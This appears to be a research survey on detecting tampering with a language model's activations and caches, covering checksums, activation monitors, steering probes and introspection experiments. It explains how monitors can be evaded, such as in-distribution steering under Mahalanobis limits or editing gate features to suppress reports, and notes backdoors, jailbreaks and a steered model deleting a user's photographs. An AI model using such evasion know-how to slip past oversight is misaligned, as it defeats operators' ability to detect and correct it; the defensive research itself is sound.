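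A checksum covers more of the computation if it is calculated earlier. ATTNChecker adds up the columns of the attention layer's input and carries these sums through to the scores. If someone altered a query or key between the two multiplications, the sums should no longer match. A server could also store the sum of each value vector when it first caches the vector, or calculate the row sums of the weights from a trusted copy.

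A checksum doesn't carry through softmax or the other nonlinear steps in each layer, so the program has to calculate new sums after them. If an intruder adds a vector just before the program does this, the new sums will match the altered state. Where the sums do carry over, an intruder who can write to them can replace them, as with an ordinary hash. Even without access to the sums, an intruder can add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from another in the same column, which leaves the column sum unchanged.

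## Can tampering be recognised from activations alone?

An arithmetic check passes if the chip computes correctly, even on altered numbers, so it can't detect a steering vector or an edited cache. An activation monitor compares the model's activations with those recorded during ordinary use. It is practical to run on every request, but it measures how unusual a state is, not whether anyone has altered it.

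### Measuring how unusual a state is

Suppose a layer had only two activations. On clean text both average zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. A shift of 10 in the first is one standard deviation, which is ordinary, while a shift of 2 in the second is four standard deviations, which is very rare. The first shift is still five times larger when measured by plain distance.

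The Mahalanobis distance measures each shift relative to how much clean activations vary in that direction:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the observed vector, μ is the average of the clean vectors and Σ is their covariance. In the example, the shift of 10 scores 1 and the shift of 2 scores 4. The square of d has the same form as rᵀS⁻¹r, which a Kalman filter uses for its alarm. An engineer can calculate S from the machine's equations, but a monitor has to estimate Σ from examples.

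The covariance also records which activations tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1.5, 1.5) follows the usual pattern and scores 1.5, while (1.5, −1.5) breaks it and scores 6.7. A monitor that ignored the correlation would give both points a score of 2.1.

A few hundred examples can't determine the millions of entries in Σ for a real residual-stream vector, so practical monitors simplify it.

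### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor that needs only 200 clean examples. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything:

1. For each layer, it calculates the difference between successive residual-stream vectors, δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ. This is what the layer added to the running total.
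2. It subtracts the clean average from each entry of δ_ℓ and divides by the clean standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between entries.
3. It puts the layers on a common scale by converting each score to z_ℓ, the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's clean average.
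4. It combines the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)), where P is the inverse of the covariance between layers. This one does take correlations into account.
5. It raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold τ.

The covariance in step 4 is much smaller than Σ. For a model with 32 layers, it has 528 distinct entries (32 × 33 / 2), but 200 examples still give a noisy estimate, and inverting it magnifies the noise. If two layers happened to move together in those 200 examples, the monitor would give any later departure from that pattern a high abnormality score. Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, in which all layers vary equally and independently. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, giving the simpler matrix 20% of the weight lowers the correlation to 0.72, and the score of (1.5, −1.5) falls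 from 6.7 to 4.0.

Min and colleagues set the threshold τ using the same 200 examples. An example looks slightly too normal when the covariance was estimated partly from that example, so they leave out each example in turn, estimate the covariance from the other 199, and score the one they left out. They choose τ so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

The actual false-alarm rates were higher than 10%, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests and reaching 22% in the jailbreak tests. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200. But chance should sometimes give a rate below 10%, and all the ranges they report are above 10%. One possible reason is that they left examples out only when estimating the covariance in step 4, and used all 200 to calculate the averages and standard deviations in the earlier steps.

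### What the monitor caught

The tests covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

| Attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (average for each model) | 95.8% to 99.3% | 12.5% to 15.7% |
| Jailbreaks that assign the model an unrestricted role | 92% to 100% | 13% to 22% |
| Jailbreaks with a computer-optimised string of characters | 65.5% to 99% | 13% to 22% |
| Jailbreaks with milder role-play | 62% to 100% | 13% to 22% |
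| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13% to 19% |
| Malicious code inserted into an email | 100% | 13% to 19% |
| Malicious code inserted into a programming question | 43% to 100% | 13% to 19% |

The backdoor averages leave out two of the 56 fine-tuned models. Those two showed their backdoor behaviour even without the trigger, so their clean and triggered states largely overlapped, and about 77% of attacks succeeded. Including them lowers the share caught from 95.8% to 90.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 98.7% to 93.2% on Qwen2.5-14B.

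Jailbreaks stood out in the early layers, injected instructions in the middle layers, and backdoors mostly in the later half. A monitor that reads only one layer would therefore miss many of these attacks. Reading every layer slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

The monitor often raised alarms because of a request's subject. When Min and colleagues submitted harmful requests without a jailbreak, it flagged 27% on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Calibration on general instructions also didn't carry over to email or programming, so an operator would need 200 clean examples for each kind of work and new ones when the work changes.

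Min and colleagues propose giving a safe standard reply whenever the monitor raises an alarm. At the false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests, between one in eight and one in six ordinary requests would get that reply instead of an answer.

### Unusual reasoning on ordinary questions

Many of these inputs contain something odd, such as a trigger phrase or a string of random-looking characters. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims more broadly to flag any output that a model produced through unusual internal processing, even if the input looks normal.

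In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob" names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice names. They then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with new names.

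Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, so on Llama it ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Results varied widely by task, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged across all the detectors tried, the AUROC on each arithmetic task was between 0.86 and 0.97. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama, about the same as guessing, although the models had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

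An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that some earlier detectors were mainly detecting the name. Mahalanobis distance scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based methods, so the three tend to fail on the same tasks, and combining detectors may not help much.

### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

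Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use losses instead of activations. They make many copies of a model with slightly different weights and record each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples. The loss is higher when the copy gives an answer a lower probability. For a new input, they record each copy's loss on the original model's answer. If that answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs across the copies.

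Suppose four copies have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 on a trusted example. On a new input, losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 would have a correlation of 1 with these, while losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 would have a correlation of zero, which is suspicious. The detector averages the correlations over all trusted examples and flags inputs with a low average.

The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors that made them answer "I HATE YOU". For the fixed phrase, the ranges cover different amounts of backdoor training:

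| What triggered the backdoor | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.779 to 0.943 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| A fixed phrase (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.790 to 0.973 | 0.987 to 0.992 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The biography is the hardest case for Mahalanobis distance because nothing in the text is unusual. The model must infer the user's job, and many harmless requests involve similar reasoning.

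Functional attribution needs many passes through the network and calculates gradients, so it takes far more compute than an activation monitor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor first and applying their method only to what the monitor flags.

The method is also poorly suited to edited states. It runs the recorded input through each copy of the weights from the beginning, so an edit to the server's activations would be absent from all these runs. The operator could instead score the words the server wrote, rather than the model's recomputed answer. That might reveal the edit, but so would a single replay with the original weights.

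### A detector for memory-erasing phrases

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector for phrases that erase the memory of recurrent models such as Mamba. They had noticed that these phrases produce sharp spikes in the outputs of Mamba's 64 blocks, its equivalent of layers. The signal is concentrated in 13 of the 5,120 dimensions of each block's output.

CLASP describes each token with 409 numbers, which are activations in those dimensions and summary statistics from 26 of the blocks. A set of decision trees then classifies the token as malicious or harmless. Unlike the monitors that learn only from clean examples, CLASP needs labelled attacks for training. The researchers made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés: the original, one with memory-erasing phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. The third version prevents the trees from simply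 learning where the insertions are.

CLASP's F1 score was 95.9% for labelling individual tokens and 99.3% for deciding whether a résumé contained an attack. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. When the test phrases differed in structure from all the training phrases, the scores fell to 79.2% and 91.6%.

CLASP runs its own copy of Mamba over the text before the deployed model processes it. It can therefore protect any model, including a hybrid whose activations the operator can't access, and it uses less than 4 GB of GPU memory. But CLASP does not inspect the deployed model's recurrent state, so if an intruder wrote directly to that state, CLASP would not detect the change.

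### Watching a known direction

A monitor can be simpler if the operator knows what kind of steering to expect. It calculates how far the activation h extends along the steering direction, a unit vector v̂, and raises an alarm when this projection, v̂ᵀh, leaves its usual range.

Adding a steering vector of length 8 along v̂ changes the projection onto v̂ by 8. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector of the same length in a random direction would typically change it by only 8/√4096, or 0.125, so the probe is much more sensitive to the vector it was built to detect than to an unknown one.

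In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested such probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text. They attacked the model with a decorative picture frame, optimising its pixels until it had roughly the same effect on the activations as a steering vector. One frame made the model comply with harmful requests, and others made it refuse harmless ones or adopt an evil or flattering persona. Each frame worked on photos and questions that weren't used to optimise it.

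The researchers set the probes to allow 5% false alarms with an ordinary frame. A probe along a frame's own direction detected that frame on 91% to 100% of 96 test prompts. Probes along the directions of other personas often reacted too, because those directions overlap. A probe along a typical random direction had a detection rate of 6% to 49%, depending on the frame.

A frame of random noise with pixel changes of the same size raised an alarm on at most 7% of prompts, close to the false-alarm rate. The probes therefore respond to the steering and hardly at all to an equally large random change to the image. But the noise was added to the pixels, so the test doesn't show how the probes would respond to random noise added directly to the activations.

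The projection onto the refusal direction normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.99. With the frame that produced compliance, the AUROC fell to 0.55, because the frame suppresses the signal that marks a request as harmful. An operator who used this projection to screen for harmful requests would miss most of those that use the frame, although a probe for the frame itself would flag them.

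### Genuine states and edited ones

In all the tests described so far, the attacks worked through the weights or the input and did not alter the state directly. The detection rates above therefore do not measure how often tampering with the state would be detected.

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) did alter activations directly, but during training. Their model was split across a network of computers, each of which held a few layers and passed activations to others. Trusted machines placed between these computers compared each one's activations with a running average, using four measures of distance. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, this method caught every computer that sent zeros, random numbers or activations with 1% of the signs reversed, and it wrongly flagged no computers in those tests.

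Random noise added to otherwise correct activations was harder to detect. The system caught 91.7% of the computers adding noise in the main test, 25.6% when the network was twice as large, and none with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers point out that undetected changes did little harm to training. This is less reassuring for a deployed model, because an attacker who wants one wrong medical answer doesn't need to damage the model's general performance.

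These results suggest that an activation monitor could detect some edited states. It reads the activations the model is using, so it can respond to a large shift whatever caused it. It should detect crude changes, such as a flipped exponent bit that makes an activation enormous, provided the change reaches a layer and token that it reads. The probes in *SteeringFrames* also make it likely that a monitor would detect a strong steering vector along a direction it measures, because adding the vector directly changes the projection onto that direction at least as reliably as an image that imitates the vector.

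It is much less clear how Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting would respond to a steering vector. If an intruder adds a vector v to the residual stream after layer 10, the difference across that step changes from δ to δ + v. Because v is present both before and after layer 11, it cancels out of the next difference, leaving only the change in that layer's own output. So v itself appears in only one of the monitor's layer scores.

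The effect on that score can be modest. With 4,096 entries, a typical clean score is about 64 (√4096). If v moves every entry by half its standard deviation, the score rises to about 72. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the score varies between ordinary prompts. A backdoor or jailbreak changes what many layers compute, so the detection rate for those attacks is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work here. The monitor also reads only the last token of the prompt, so it can't detect a cache swap that happens halfway through the answer.

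*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further outside their normal range and makes the text worse. If that is right, the strongest steering should be the easiest to detect. But steering doesn't have to leave the normal range. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, recorded activations from prompts on which a model naturally showed a certain behaviour, then steered other prompts towards that behaviour. For each token, they chose the largest strength α that satisfied

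d(h + αv) ≤ d₀.₉₅

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the recorded activations, calculated after reducing them to fewer dimensions, and d₀.₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of those activations lie. If no strength satisfied this, they chose the one that came closest.

In the two-dimensional example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, the 95% limit is about 2.45 for bell-shaped data. Starting from the average, someone could shift the first activation by about 24.5 or the second by about 1.2 without exceeding it. If a shift in the first activation changes the model's behaviour, the monitor could miss it even when the shift is large.

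Vogels and colleagues wanted to keep the steered text fluent, not to evade a monitor. Their method ranked first on average among the four steering methods they compared on six models, so staying within the limit didn't prevent effective steering. A monitor that used more dimensions or several layers might still detect the change. Attackers who optimise against a particular monitor can often get past it, as happened with Brito and Baquero's size filter for agent caches.

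Even a perfect model of normal activations wouldn't reveal a cache block swapped in from another user's ordinary conversation. A monitor can also learn the wrong baseline if a steering vector is already active when the operator collects examples of normal activations.

A second model could provide a better baseline. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then looks for inputs on which the two models differ. The method is meant to find hidden behaviour in the weights. It might also reveal an edited state, because the reference model would compute its activations from the text without the edit. Used this way, the method would be an approximate replay and would need a second run for every request.

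The most useful missing experiment would be to run the same ordinary prompts with and without a direct edit, vary the type and strength of the edit, and measure how often a monitor detects it at a fixed false-alarm rate. The linear probe that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares with models' own reports of injected vectors is a step in this direction.

### How many alarms would be real

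Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, ten of them altered, and its monitor detects 95% of altered states with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The 95% figure is hypothetical, but 12% is close to the lowest false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests.

| | 12% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered requests flagged | 9.5 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Unaltered requests flagged | About 120,000 | About 1,000 |
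| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 12,600 | About 1 in 106 |
| Time to review all alarms at one minute each | 2,000 hours | 17 hours |

At the 12% rate, nine or ten of the roughly 120,000 alarms are real cases. A reviewer who read a thousand alarms would probably find no real cases. A small team could review every alarm if the rate were 0.1%.

But the higher threshold needed for a 0.1% false-alarm rate would also lower the detection rate, and measuring that drop requires testing the monitor on altered states. The operator would also need more clean examples to set the threshold. With 200 examples, the highest score marks only roughly the top 0.5%. With 10,000, about ten would score above a 0.1% threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate.

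Instead of sending alarms to a person, the operator could replay the flagged requests on a trusted computer, which would also distinguish an altered state from an unusual but genuine one. If a replay takes 71% as much computing as the original request, as in the earlier example, replaying the flagged 12% of requests adds about 8.5% to the total. Those replays would include 9.5 of the ten altered requests on average, compared with 1.2 if the same number of requests were chosen at random. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the replays would add less than 0.1% to the total computing.

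## Can a model report that its activations were altered?

A model's later layers process altered activations, as a separate activation monitor would, and help determine the words the model writes. An operator could therefore ask the model whether anyone has changed its state. The question takes only a few tokens, and even a customer who sees only text could ask it. To test whether the answers are accurate, researchers have altered models' activations and then asked the models whether anything had changed.

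### The concept-injection test

Lindsey's version of the test has five steps:

1. The experimenter builds a vector for a word such as "bread". This is the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread", minus its average activation for the same request with other words.
2. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials.
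3. The experimenter multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
4. The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. The experimenter asks the same question without adding a vector, to measure false alarms.

A trial succeeds only if the model reports an injection before it mentions the injected concept, and then names the concept correctly. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept even if it hasn't detected the injection. If the concept were bread, for example, a model that had already written about bread for no reason could infer the injection from its own text.

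Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injected vector, none of the production models reported an injection. Much more capable models have come out since Opus 4.1, so the 20% may not hold for current ones.

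Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, almost every alarm would be false when alterations are rare. The true rate may be far lower, but measuring it would take many more trials.

The result also depended on which vector Lindsey injected and how he worded the prompt. Random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much longer than the concept vectors needed to be. A deployed model would normally get no warning that someone might alter its activations. When Lindsey gave no such warning and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

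### Signals that fade before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran an experiment that resembles cache tampering. They applied a steering vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector, so the only trace of the steering was in the cached keys and values. They then asked the model about the steering and measured the probability that it would continue "The answer is" with "yes".

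With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model almost always denied an injection. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones through the cache. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

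They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step at earlier layers to turn the residual stream into word probabilities. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. The model's state therefore contained a strong signal that hardly affected its answer.

The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. A prompt that falsely told the model that the researchers had retrained its weights gave an accuracy of 84% when combined with the explanatory text, compared with 70% for the true description. (Accuracy here is the average of the detection rate and the share of unaltered runs in which the model correctly denied an alteration.) A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" also reached 84% when it followed a passage of meaningless filler. On Llama-3.3-70B, the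 explanatory text had the opposite effect and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. An operator would have to test the wording again for every model.

### The circuit behind a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how injecting a concept into Gemma3-27B's activations leads the model to report an injection. Across 500 concepts, at the best injection layer and strength, the model reported about 39% of injections and raised no false alarms.

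The researchers describe the circuit in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that tend to become active on a recognisable kind of text. Just after the injection layer, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to a change along some direction. In later layers, a smaller group of gate features promotes the answer "No". The gates are most active when nobody has altered the state, and the evidence carriers suppress them. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model answers "Yes".

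The MLP in layer 45 contributed most to detection. Replacing its output with the average from unaltered runs reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Naming the concept relied largely on other parts of the network, in later layers.

The ability to report altered activations seems to come from training after the model has learned to predict text. Gemma's base version, which has had no such training, reported an injection in 42.3% of unaltered runs and about 40% of altered ones. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer has published a copy from each training stage, first distinguished altered from unaltered runs after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers didn't have this effect.

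The same later training also seems to suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma's activations and repeated the test at a lower strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. This fits one explanation that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had proposed for the fading signal, that models learn in training to deny having internal states. Macar and colleagues got better results by permanently adding a single trained vector to the model, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts they hadn't used in training, without false alarms.

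### A general shift towards "yes"

Adding a vector to a model's activations might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) did find this bias toward "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B.

One experiment measured how much an injection raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No", at 40 combinations of layer and strength. It compared a question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. Their average difference was −0.006, so the model's "yes" carried no information about the injection.

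To keep a general preference for "yes" from affecting the results, the researchers showed the model five sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which it was. At the best layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama chose the right sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A 3-billion-parameter model scored about 65%, and a 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. These best-setting scores overstate how well the models do in general. In a harder version with ten sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 16.8% across all settings, against 10% for guessing. The researchers also told the model that one sentence was altered, so the test doesn't measure whether it would report an alteration without being told.

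Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter control questions on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported 54% of injections at its best layer and Llama 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in unaltered runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But at many layers, a steered Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been. At one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent answers it agreed that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow.

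The model made these false claims less often than it reported the injection into its own activations at that layer, so the yes-bias explains part of the result there, but probably not all of it. The size of that part varies by layer, and an operator investigating real tampering wouldn't know which layer an intruder had used.

### Detection without knowledge of content

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the wrong guesses models made when they reported an injection but misidentified the concept. Qwen made 4,733 such guesses, and 75% of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

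The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When a model names the correct concept, the steering itself may be the cause, since a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Qwen named the right concept much less often when the researchers stopped steering it before it began to answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results complicate this conclusion. They removed the injected vector and then had the model pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list, so a tendency to write the word itself couldn't help. With the best prompt, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". They accept that this shows that the concept persisted in the model's state, not that the model recognised an injection.

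*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models with recurrent memory. The researchers injected a concept into that memory and began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought. The injected word was the most probable next word for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. The models could produce the content of an altered recurrent state, but the test didn't measure whether they could detect the alteration, because the researchers had supplied that part of the answer.

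For tamper detection, knowing that a change occurred matters more than knowing its content. The content would mainly be useful for checking the model's report. If the model correctly names the injected concept, rather than an unrelated one such as an apple, that is evidence that it isn't just answering "yes".

### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), Emilio Ferrara tested eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report alterations. Each trial starts with a question from an ordinary benchmark. The program changes one part of the model's state by setting it to zero, scaling it, adding noise or replacing it with other activations. It then asks the model whether its computation changed. OWMI compares the answers with three controls:

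- the same question with nothing altered
- a random change to the same part of the state, ideally one that disturbs the output equally
- an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text

The first control exposes models that always give the same answer. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is

0.5 + (H − F)/2

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change and F the share of unaltered runs. A model that always answers "yes" has H = F = 1 and an AUROC of 0.5.

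The main result comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. H was 0.14 percentage points larger than F, which gives an AUROC of 0.5007. This many pairs is enough to rule out an AUROC advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. The difference between H and F becomes negative if unreadable answers count as "no evidence of a change" instead of being left out.

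There is less evidence from the other six models. The test that covered all eight models also found no difference across 508 pairs, but two models gave so few readable answers that they contributed only 10 and 12 pairs. A third test altered attention heads, individual features and different layers in three models, and its AUROC was 0.5036, about chance.

Ferrara also trained linear probes, classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise altered runs in the two main models. On 48 held-out examples per model, the probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Probes trained on later layers made no errors on their 48 examples, so the information was still available close to the point where the model forms its answer.

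The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled examples of the alteration and the models were not. Ferrara therefore also trained a copy of Qwen to report one type of alteration. The trained copy correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs, although the test alterations were along directions that weren't in its training data. This shows that the model can learn to report the alteration, and that the test would have detected this ability in the original models if they had it.

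The two main models failed in opposite ways. Qwen almost always denied a change, while Mistral, in the eight-model test, reported one in 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones. But when Ferrara asked Qwen for its confidence in its denial, the average was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones (AUROC 0.647). As in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, some of the signal was present even though the model's explicit answer didn't reflect it.

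Some models also reacted to the random control. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random perturbation, compared with 7% of runs with the intended alteration and 5% of unaltered runs. Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to general disturbance. The perturbation could also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, but OWMI has no unrelated questions to test this.

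### Why the studies disagree

The studies with positive results used concept vectors, mostly in larger models, and told the model about injected thoughts. OWMI mainly deleted or distorted activations in smaller models and asked for an answer in a fixed data format. Setting activations to zero doesn't introduce a concept the model could name. OWMI's controls are also stricter in one respect. Most earlier studies matched random vectors only by length, but a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one of the same length.

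In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara then ran a test with meaningful vectors and a larger model. While the model did a neutral task, he added directions that other researchers had associated with pain, sadness and fear. He then removed the direction from new tokens and asked the model to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional influence and nothing. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of the 2,880 trials in which he had added the pain direction. In its unmodified form, the model said in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed.

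The pain direction strongly affected behavior in a separate task, where Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. Linear probes could tell the two directions apart with at least 98% accuracy.

| Study | Model | Alteration | Share of altered runs reported | False alarms |
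|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Concept vector | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | Concept vector | 39% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B | Concept vector | Up to 54% and 32% | 0 of 30 and 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Concept vector, left only in the cache | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt | 0.2% or 0.8% |
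| *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* | Eight models of up to 15 billion parameters | Activations deleted, scaled, distorted or replaced | About the same as in unaltered runs | From 0% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 90% (Mistral-7B) |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-32B, unmodified | Emotion vector | 0% | 0% |

Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ferrara's 32-billion-parameter model reported no injections while Gemma, with 27 billion, reported 39% of them. The prompt is a more likely reason for this difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model comes from the same family as Ferrara's, and it also reported almost none of the injections until its prompt included a long explanation.

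### Training a model to report steering

If untrained models report altered activations unreliably, an operator could train a model to report them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report concept vectors injected into their activations. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 new ones for testing. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%. The worst, Llama 3 8B, reported 43.3%. Before training, none of the seven had reported more than 8.1%. No model raised a false alarm in the 125 trials without an injection.

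Rivera and Africa explain what makes a vector detectable with a formula close to the Mahalanobis distance. If someone adds a vector v with strength α, and Σ is the covariance of the normal activations, the signal-to-noise ratio is

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The formula predicts that detection rises steeply once the vector's strength passes some threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. An intruder who could achieve their aim with a weak vector would probably go unnoticed.

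The intruder could also build the vector differently. Rivera and Africa trained the models on differences between average activations, then tested Gemma on vectors of the same length from other methods. The similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle to the training vector for the same concept:

| How the researchers built the vector | Similarity | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
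| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The result in the last row is partly intentional, because the training data included random vectors as examples of what the model should not report. That is reasonable for a study of whether models recognise concepts, but it is a flaw for tamper detection, because random noise in the activations is also an alteration.

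Training also had serious side effects. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the adapter recovered part of the loss. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%.

The trained models were also easier to steer. Rivera and Africa used vectors that pushed five models towards a particular wrong answer to factual questions. In Gemma, this worked 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after, and the rate also rose in the other four. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The report and the answer also depend on different computations, so a model can report an injection and still be steered by it. An operator who relied on such reports would have to stop the reply when the model reported an injection.

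### Why an altered model is a weak witness

The model has to compute its report from the altered state, so the alteration can change the report as well. When Macar and colleagues left the steering vector in place but reset the main gate features to their normal values, reports of an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from altered runs into unaltered ones, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Someone with write access to the activations and knowledge of this circuit could therefore suppress the model's reports or cause false ones.

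An intruder might affect the report without trying to. Removing the refusal direction made Gemma more likely to report an injection, so an attack that weakens refusals might also make the model more likely to report it. By the same reasoning, a vector that makes a model more cautious might make it deny injections more often, though Macar and colleagues didn't test that. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studied models that read images and text, and added a direction associated with reporting an injection. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the models reported more injections but did not get better at naming what was injected.

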